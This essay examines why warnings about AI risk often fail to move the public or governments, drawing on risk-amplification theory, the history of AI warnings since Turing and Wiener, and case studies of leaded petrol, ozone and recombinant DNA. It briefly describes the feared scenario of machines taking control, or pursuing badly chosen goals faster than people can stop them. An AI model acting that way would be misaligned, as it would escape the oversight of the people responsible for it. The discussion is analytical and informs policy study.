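# Why AI safety warnings often fail to reach the public and policymakers

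## What it means for a warning to fail

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists have warned that people may build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Some later warnings include the possibility of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which writers on the subject call existential risk. Here, a warning is a public or official statement by someone with relevant expertise that a technology may cause serious harm.

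Complaints that AI safety warnings "fail" conflate several situations. Hardly anyone may have heard the warning, or officials may have heard it and done nothing. The warning may also have been mistaken, in which case doing nothing was the right response, if only by luck.

### Reach and uptake

A warning has reach if an audience has heard it, and uptake if that audience then changes its beliefs, priorities or actions.

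A warning can reach many people and persuade few of them. On 15 May 1951, in the BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing said it was not unreasonable to think of digital computers as brains. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his question about where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that broadcasts on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station, usually drew around 90,000 listeners, including a disproportionate number of academics and artists. Jones found only one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong, who disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused words, not because he feared it. He rejected Turing's premise before considering the danger. One review is weak evidence about 90,000 people, but an expert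 had expressed a similar doubt in the same series. Ten days before Turing's talk, the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly".

A warning can fail because few people hear it, because people hear it but don't believe it, or because they believe it but care more about other problems, such as food prices. Publicity can help with the first kind of failure, but it helps much less with the other two.

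### Right or wrong, heeded or ignored

Neither reach nor uptake depends on whether the warning is true. Once truth comes in, there are four possible outcomes.

| | People act in time | People do not act in time |
|---|---|---|
| **The harm is real** | Right and heeded: people prevent or reduce the harm | Right and ignored: a missed warning |
| **The harm is unreal, or much smaller than claimed** | Wrong and heeded: a false alarm that costs money, delay or lost benefits | Wrong and ignored: a false alarm that costs little |

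Most complaints about unheeded warnings concern warnings that were correct but ignored. An audience that acted on every warning would never miss a correct one, but it would also act needlessly on every false alarm. Even a long list of missed warnings therefore cannot by itself prove that a society listens too little. Proving that would also require counting the false alarms that looked just as convincing at the time.

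Real cases are hard to sort into these cells. When people heed a sound warning, the harm does not happen, and the warning can later look exactly like a false alarm. A warning about something still in the future cannot be sorted yet. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, points out that in sixty years nobody had observed the runaway growth in machine intelligence on which many extinction scenarios rest. That is a fair objection to anyone who predicted such growth by a given date, but it cannot settle whether a warning about machines that nobody had yet built was sound.

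A warning can also deserve a response even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a warning has a 1-in-20 chance of being right, and a $1 million precaution would completely prevent the $100 million harm it predicts. The expected loss from ignoring the warning is $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings will later look like false alarms. People who reject a warning may be disputing the probability of the harm, its size, the cost of the precaution or whether the precaution would work.

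### The social amplification of risk

The most widely used account of what happens to a warning between its source and the people who might act on it comes from research on nuclear power and pollution. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation, yet the accident devastated the utility, brought stricter regulation and turned many people against nuclear power. They also saw the reverse, which they called attenuation, when people showed little interest in serious and well-documented hazards such as indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

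The process starts with a signal, which is any information about a risk that a person gets from direct experience or from someone else. A message about factory emissions, for example, can carry a fact (how many milligrams are emitted a day, and who measured them), an inference (the emissions threaten health), a value judgement (they exceed the allowable level) and a symbol ("big business"). Anyone who passes the message on can strengthen, weaken, add or delete any of these. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or deleting symbols was the most powerful of these changes. They noted that a message from a group of Nobel laureates may get attention that an industry press release does not.

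The signal then travels through what they call amplification stations: the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks of friends and colleagues, and public agencies. The message can change twice at each station, once when people there interpret it and again when they reword it for the next audience.

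How a warning changes depends on who passes it on. Scientists can narrow it before anyone else sees it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied a fumigant called ethylene dibromide when the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater. Its assessors concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although they knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, so from the start the press and politicians heard about contaminated food and water but not air. Journalists can raise concern through the sheer volume of their reports, whether or not the reports are accurate, and through drama. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor spread fear well beyond Pennsylvania. Political groups attach an ideology to the risk and recruit around it. Friends and co-workers help people judge whether their worry is normal,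 which can increase or reduce it. Agencies often try to reduce alarm but increase it instead. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that if regulators announce that a contaminant poses only a very low risk compared with others, the public may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who will be harmed.

The 1988 paper also proposes a sequence of steps for how people respond to a warning. A person filters out most of what arrives, decodes the rest, applies mental shortcuts to it, attaches values, discusses it with peers, forms an intention, and then acts or decides to tolerate the risk. A warning can stop at any of these steps. Some signals get further because of what they seem to imply about future risk. For example, the paper lists officials resigning on grounds of conscience among the events with high signal value, since the public may infer that managers are hiding something.

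Secondary effects follow, including lasting attitudes, lost sales, political pressure, new regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of institutions or of other technologies. People perceive these effects and react to them, which produces a third round of effects. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all makers fell by more than a quarter. Attenuation also has secondary effects, but they are harder to see because they consist of protective measures that nobody demands.

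Researchers have kept using and extending the framework. *Social amplification, social representations and identity processes* (Breakwell, 2014) combines it with psychological theories about how people form shared pictures of a risk, and *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) gives distrust of institutions an important role in amplification. But the framework fits AI warnings imperfectly. Its developers began with "risk events" such as accidents and discoveries of pollution, whereas for most of the history of AI warnings there was no such event to point to. They also called their scheme "fledgling", left open whether it could ever predict a public response, and denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. The framework is therefore useful for describing how a message changes, but not for deciding which cell of the table a warning belongs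 in.

### A chain of stages

A cruder model makes one feature of the problem easy to see. Suppose a warning must pass five stages before it leads to action. A researcher who is worried has to speak publicly; other scientists have to treat the concern as credible; journalists have to report it; the public or its representatives have to rank it as urgent; and a government has to do something. If each stage has its own chance of success, the chance of action is the product:

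P(action) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every stage is at 0.7, the result is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so about five in six warnings never lead to action, even though no single stage stops most of them. If one stage drops to 0.2 and the others stay at 0.7, the result falls to 0.7⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.05. Making one of the other stages perfect would then raise it only to about 0.07, while restoring the weak stage to 0.7 would bring it back to 0.17. More press coverage, for example, will achieve little if most of the loss happens because researchers keep quiet.

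These figures are illustrative, not measured, and real stages are not independent. A warning that impresses other scientists is probably also easier to report and legislate on. Suppose half of all warnings have a 0.9 chance at every stage and the other half 0.5. The average chance at the first stage is still 0.7, but the overall chance of action is now about 0.31, nearly double the first answer. Multiplying the chances is exact only if each one is the chance of passing a stage *given* that the warning has passed all the earlier ones.

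Real warnings also skip stages, as when a scientist briefs a minister directly, and they can be repeated. Ten independent attempts at 0.17 each would give about an 84 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But repeated warnings about the same danger are far from independent, since an audience that has dismissed one may dismiss the next for the same reason. A high pass rate is not good in itself, because a chain that lets every warning through also lets through false alarms. A stage is useful when a sound warning is more likely to pass it than an unsound one, as with scientific criticism at its best.

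### Seventy-five years of AI warnings

The fear is older than the computer. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Among scientists, Turing had already expressed the core of it in 1951, in a BBC talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He thought that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He said this in a few sentences at the end of a talk mostly about how to educate a machine. The text later became so obscure that in 1996 the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in a series for documents "otherwise not readily available".

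The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published his warning in a more prominent place, the journal *Science*, on 6 May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Such machines can also act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may come too late to do any good. If we cannot interfere once the machine has started, Wiener concluded, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. He also described a machine that learns war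 from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

Four months later *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a celebrated checkers program. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

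Wiener had rejected that premise at the start of his article, as a popular error, but his argument hardly needs it to be false. The owner of the bottle factory gets exactly what he asked for, through rules that people wrote, and it ruins him. Samuel's reply counts against the idea of a machine that rebels, but it doesn't address a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal faster than anyone can stop it. Turing had recognized this problem in his May 1951 talk, where he said that although a machine can do only what we order it to do, we may not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

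Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's and wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and had died too soon to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". He was, in effect, treating the warning as a false alarm. That was reasonable for the computers of 1981, but Wiener had tied the danger to machines that would operate at a "higher and higher psychological level", and those did not yet exist.

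Wiener also had a public audience. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a long interview in *U.S. News & World Report*, he said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand unless people took a realistic attitude. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with humanity's old fear that its own devices might destroy it.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) made the next addition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers mostly date to 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was hopeful as well as worried. He began by saying that human survival depends on building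 such a machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) quoted the passage in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* but stopped just before that condition. Walsh only wanted a definition of the explosion, but the words he left out contain the warning, which makes this a small, clear case of attenuation at a station.

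For decades afterwards such fears were, in the words of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), "mostly confined to the realm of fantasy". Attention returned with *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far beyond human intelligence would threaten humanity's existence. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak also issued warnings in those years, and *The New Yorker* ran a long profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015). Open letters followed in 2023, including a one-sentence statement in May in which hundreds of experts and company leaders put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warnings drew attention around the world in the summer and autumn of 2026, after incidents with AI agents and a researcher's public resignation in September.

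Through all this, the central claim changed little. A listener in 1951 could have learned from Turing that machines may come to surpass people, who may then be unable to control them. Wiener added the dangers of speed and badly chosen purposes, Good added the feedback loop, and later writers spoke more bluntly of extinction. Even so, the public memory of the idea is short. *Will AI kill us all*, an October 2026 paper, places the "true origin" of the extinction warning in a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, although Good had published the mechanism it describes some eighteen years earlier.

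The claim stayed fairly steady while attention to it rose, collapsed and rose again, so its content cannot explain the swings. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* attributes the long period of inattention partly to the technology, which for years delivered less than its promoters had promised. If that is right, much of the inattention was sensible, because people were judging the warning by the machines that existed at the time. Wiener had already objected to this way of judging in 1960. He argued that our understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance, and that people who wait to see what a fast machine does may learn of the danger only when it is too late to turn it off.

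## What happened to earlier warnings about technology

People ignored sound warnings about technology long before anyone warned about AI. The best-known collection of such cases comes from the European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Union's source of environmental information. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee et al., 2001) presented 14 case histories, including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. A second volume (EEA, 2013) brought the total to 34 and added leaded petrol, mercury, second-hand smoke and the pesticide DDT.

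### How the agency chose its cases, and what delayed action

The 2001 volume's editors asked experts on each hazard when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators did or failed to do about it, what costs and benefits followed, and what later decision-makers can learn. The editors also asked them to judge decisions in the spirit of their day and not with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report from the time.

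For the 2013 volume, the editors took advice on topics from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health. They approached only authors who had studied a case extensively, and other experts reviewed the drafts. This is a good way to get well-informed histories, but the cases are not a representative sample of warnings because the editors were looking for instructive hazards.

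Only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action, and even some of those are disputed. The agency counts the European ban on growth hormones for cattle among the five. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the 2001 volume, Maynard pointed out that the EU imposed the ban against the advice of its own scientific committee and the World Health Organization.

In most of the other cases, years or decades passed between the first credible warning and effective action, and in some more than a century. Doctors reported radiation injuries in 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898. *Twelve late lessons* (Harremoës et al., 2001), the closing analysis of a European Environment Agency volume, found that adequate information often existed well before regulators acted, but either did not reach the right decision-makers early enough or was discounted by them. It judged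 that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Political will was lacking, it argued, because the costs of prevention are tangible and immediate and it is clear who will pay them, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people whom nobody can yet identify.

Officials also treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. British scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and the government later reassured the public that nobody had found certain kinds of harm. But researchers did not start testing whether cows passed the disease to their calves until 1989, and the research eventually showed that they did.

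In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, an editor of both volumes, listed common barriers to acting on early warnings. They include opposition from powerful companies, short-term thinking in politics and finance, poor analysis of costs and benefits, and a failure to involve the public. Another is the gap between the strong evidence scientists want before they call something a cause and the weaker evidence that can justify timely action. Gee also described three chemicals that regulators acted against quickly. For each one, four to seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of reduced sperm counts, were enough because the harm was so unusual.

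### The search for false alarms

The 2001 book collected missed warnings, but its editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution. They found none that they considered strong enough. edie reported that the editors had two candidates for later study: sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium computer bug.

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Its critics say it leads governments to regulate imaginary risks. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 alleged cases of this by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works by critics of regulation.

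They define a "regulatory false positive" as a case in which regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, but later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase "high confidence" comes from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change scale, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but deciding to study the matter further does not. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national ones, and then individual papers.

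| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Number | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic looked at only one of several harms | Nuclear power |
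| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one risk creates another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Meets both parts of the definition | Saccharin |

The US government required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in 1977 after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers does not operate in people. US regulators also delayed approving irradiated food for years, which reviews since the early 1980s have found safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a severe return of a crop disease, but the disease did much less damage than expected. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The corn and flu programs were responses to natural hazards, so the study found only two clear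 false alarms about technology.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox had already criticized the journal version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that they had called many highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstration of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. If he was right, their criteria could count false positives as real risks.

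The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objected in a comment that Cambridge Network published that this definition counts a campaign against a harmless product as a false positive only if a regulator gives in to it. The MMR scare, for example, does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though large studies found no link to autism and vaccination rates in Britain fell. The definition also requires high confidence in safety, which excludes even more cases because few suspects can ever pass so strict a test. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

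The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. Four out of 88 is under 5 per cent. Excluding the unresolved cases, the trade-offs and the narrow definitions leaves 28 real risks and four false positives, or one false positive in eight. In this reference, an alarm can be false whether or not a regulator acted on it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share would rise to 15 in 43, about a third. That is too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

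Still, the study casts serious doubt on the critics' own lists of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner judged almost a third of the listed cases to be real risks, and some of these are hard to dispute. For example, one 1994 book listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm.

### Why these collections give no base rate

Neither the 34 histories nor the 88 complaints can show how often warnings about technology turn out to be right, because the editors who chose the histories were looking for neglected hazards and the critics who made the complaints were looking for overreaction.

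A history of correct warnings that were ignored does not show how likely a new warning is to be right unless it also counts the warnings that were wrong. Suppose experts in one country issue 40 warnings and experts in another issue 2,000, and 20 are right in each country. If both governments ignore all of them, a historian in either country could write the same book about 20 missed warnings. Yet a new warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right in the first country and a 1 per cent chance in the second.

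Searching harder for the missing cases would only partly help. Maynard asked how anyone could tell that a precaution had been unnecessary. A company may abandon a drug because of a worrying laboratory test, and then nobody will learn whether it would have hurt patients. He added that we have no way of knowing how often regulators get things right. The millennium bug shows the same difficulty. When the year 2000 arrived with only trivial computer failures, the agencies in charge of repairs credited the repairs, while sceptics said most of the money had been wasted, and the outcome was consistent with both views.

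A better way to study warnings is to collect them first and then check which were right. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* judges 31 health warnings about technology from the 1950s and 1960s with decades of hindsight, and looks for features that could have separated the true from the false at the outset. The sample is small, however, and includes only warnings that became controversies.

### Leaded petrol

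In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens fell ill. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a one-day conference, at which public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public as well. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for more research.

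According to the European Environment Agency, the lead industry held a virtual monopoly on research into lead's health effects from 1925 until the 1970s, which left regulators dependent on evidence from the companies they were supposed to regulate. Industry scientists argued that the lead levels normal in people's blood were natural and therefore safe. In the 1960s Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured lead in rocks and seawater, argued that normal levels were far above natural ones. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that public health agencies violated their duties when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger.

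Robert Kehoe, the leaded petrol industry's leading medical scientist, had insisted for decades that critics prove actual harm to the public. The demand was effective because it sounded like ordinary scientific caution, and because hardly anyone outside the industry had the money and laboratories to meet it. To keep selling leaded petrol, the industry only had to keep the question open, not show that the petrol was safe.

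Gee found the same strategy, which historians call manufacturing doubt, in the histories of tobacco, asbestos, benzene and beryllium. The tobacco industry's public relations firms adopted the phrase "sound science" for science that supported the industry's position. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited reputable scientists in advance and sent them to the news media to deny a risk or make it look uncertain, whether or not the risk was real. They suspect that some of the 88 alleged false alarms began this way. A company can also have an honest objection to a bad study, so its financial interest is a reason to check its claims but doesn't refute them.

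The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly for health reasons and partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants. Between 1976 and 1980 average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

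### The ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as a safe replacement for the toxic and flammable gases in early refrigerators. For more than forty years nobody suspected that they could harm the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

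The scientists who warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer had a mechanism but no measured loss of ozone. Manufacturers attacked the theory as speculation, and the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, dismissed it as science fiction. DuPont also said it would stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard, which left the burden of proof with the critics. But some companies that used CFCs did not side with the manufacturers. Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, and the US banned most aerosol uses the next year.

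After that, progress slowed. Scientists' estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, and refrigeration and air conditioning had no easy substitute for CFCs. In 1985 researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency's editors call this discovery essentially serendipitous because the research had another purpose. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out completely. They signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole. By then DuPont supported international limits and was working on replacements that it could sell.

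### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after a colleague warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

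About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weakened to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety built up.

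The feared disaster never happened. The safeguards may have helped, but many biologists came to think the original fear was exaggerated, so the warning was probably largely wrong, even though scientists heeded it. Heeding it held back research only a little, since the pause lasted about seven months and the rules loosened as people learned more. Critics also complained that the scientists had discussed only laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes.

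### What separates the three cases

| | Leaded petrol | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to main action | 1925 to the 1970s | 1974 to 1987 | 1974 to 1976 |
| Measurable evidence | Mostly in industry hands until the 1960s | A theory at first, then a measured hole in 1985 | No evidence of harm |
| Visible harm | Poisoned workers, but slow and hidden damage to the public | None until 1985 | None |
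| Substitutes | Alcohol blends and better refining, at higher cost | Easy for aerosols, slower for refrigeration | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories |
| Opposing interest | Strong and united | Strong, then divided | Weak at first |

The strength of the opposing interest fits the order of the responses much better than visible harm does. Leaded petrol had killed people before the 1925 conference and got the slowest response, while recombinant DNA had hurt nobody and got the fastest. At Asilomar, the scientists who gave the warning were also the ones whose work the precautions would restrict, and they could expect to get their experiments back. Substitutes seem to matter partly because they weaken the opposition, as when a manufacturer sees that it can make money from the replacement.

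Three cases cannot prove this, especially when they were chosen for their differences. The requests also differed greatly in difficulty, since a few hundred scientists can pause their work for seven months far more easily than the world can change the fuels it uses. But the ozone case shows that governments can act on a warning that, like most warnings about future AI, begins as an argument about a mechanism before anyone has measured any damage.

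### When precaution pays

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* concludes that the amount of proof needed before acting should depend on the size of the possible harm, the benefits of the activity, the alternatives, and the consequences of acting needlessly or wrongly failing to act.

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *L* the loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Assume for now that the precaution works perfectly. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *p × L*, while acting on it costs *C* whether or not the warning is right. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when *C < p × L*, or

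*p > C / L*

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking when the warning has more than a 1/50, or 2 per cent, chance of being right. Acting on 100 such warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right, costs 100. On average five are right, which prevents losses of 5 × 50 = 250, so the policy saves a net 150 even though 95 warnings are wrong. If each warning had a 2 per cent chance, an average of two would be right and the policy would break even. Below 2 per cent, it would lose money on average.

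A government that followed this rule would produce many false positives whenever precautions were cheap and the possible losses large. Hansen and Tickner's small number of false positives, if accurate, may therefore mean that regulators waited for too much evidence, and it doesn't show that they judged the risks well. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that regulators have missed more real dangers because they concentrated on avoiding false positives.

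### Where the rule breaks down

Precautions often prevent only part of the loss. If one prevents a fraction *e*, the threshold becomes *C / (e × L)*. In the example above, a precaution that prevents half the loss is worth taking if the warning has more than a 4 per cent chance of being right. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold is 10 per cent, so warnings that are right 5 per cent of the time no longer justify it.

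A precaution can also do harm, which has to be weighed against its benefits. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have noted that caution protects people only if removing one hazard creates no significant new risk. Some refiners replaced lead in petrol with the chemical MTBE, which became one of the 14 cases in the 2001 volume because it lasts so long in the environment.

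Swine flu shows how much these corrections can matter. In 1976 President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccine. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the US economy about $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic about $3.9 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, the threshold for funding the vaccine was about a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic if the new flu was as bad as the 1957 one, and 3.5 per cent if it was as bad as the 1968 one. Ford's experts voted unanimously to go ahead, which is understandable on these figures.

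But officials vaccinated only 40 million of some 200 million Americans before they suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Including state spending and more than 4,100 lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $224 million, which raises the thresholds to about 3 and 6 per cent before counting the deaths. If vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented only a fifth of the loss, the thresholds rise to 16 and 29 per cent.

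The government also had an option between full action and doing nothing. One member of its vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the disease control agency and a few others apparently discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long if the flu did return. They may have been right about the delay, but the full committee never properly debated this cheaper precaution, which would have left the larger one available.

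Often nobody knows *p*. The European Environment Agency's editors reserve the word "risk" for cases where people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under "uncertainty" people know the outcomes but not the probabilities, and under "ignorance" they know neither. CFCs before 1974 were a case of ignorance, and no formula could have helped. Under uncertainty the rule can still be useful, because people only have to judge whether the probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 2 per cent and even the sceptics say 5, they can stop arguing about the exact number. If informed people's estimates run from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the rule does not settle anything.

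Some people mean something other than this calculation by precaution. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* explains that people usually understand the stronger versions of the principle as alternatives to weighing expected costs and benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology*, called the principle "literally incoherent" because there are risks on every side, so it forbids both action and inaction. That objection has less force against the threshold, which bases the decision on the larger expected loss, and against the European Commission's guidance of 2000. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station* says that under this guidance, officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.

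Sunstein's problem returns when the possible loss is extremely large. If *L* is human extinction, the threshold *C / L* is close to zero, and almost any warning seems to justify almost any precaution. Warnings about losses this large can also conflict. Anyone who agrees with I. J. Good that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early has to count a long delay as a danger. With vast losses possible on both sides, the threshold doesn't settle the choice until someone can say which loss is more probable, and by how much.

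## How scientific caution and expert disagreement weaken the message

Governments usually ask scientists which loss is more probable. But scientists may publish milder estimates than they privately believe, and when they disagree, listeners can pick the estimate they prefer. The best evidence on understatement comes from climate science.

### Erring on the side of least drama

In the 2013 paper *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that if climate scientists have a bias, it is towards understating climate change, although sceptics often accuse them of exaggerating it. They suggested that scientists tend to demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

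Researchers compared old climate projections with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year, more than 50 per cent faster. In the summer of 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank well below the panel's worst-case projection. The panel's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

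Scientists have also predicted too much change. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and the sea rose by less than the report's middle estimate. The temperature projections in the next three reports, taken together, were about right. Brysse and colleagues concede that they had only a few projections to check, and that forecasts may lag behind a climate that changes in sudden jumps, even if forecasters are bold. The measurements are therefore good evidence that scientists underestimated several changes, but weaker evidence of why they did.

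Scientists may be cautious partly because they fear looking alarmist. In February 1992 NASA warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its researchers had found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound there. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole did form.

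Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC published. This is one scientist's direct testimony of a gap between what scientists believed privately and what was said publicly.

Brysse and colleagues think scientists would lean this way even if nobody attacked them. Scientists value restraint and detachment, and they can lose their colleagues' trust by making a dramatic claim. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational, even though no industry or political party cared about the answer. Standard statistical methods are cautious in a similar way. A researcher who insists on 95 per cent confidence will rarely announce an effect that isn't there but may often miss one that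 is. This caution protects science from fads and does little harm unless somebody has to act before the evidence is complete.

### How a panel loses the upper tail

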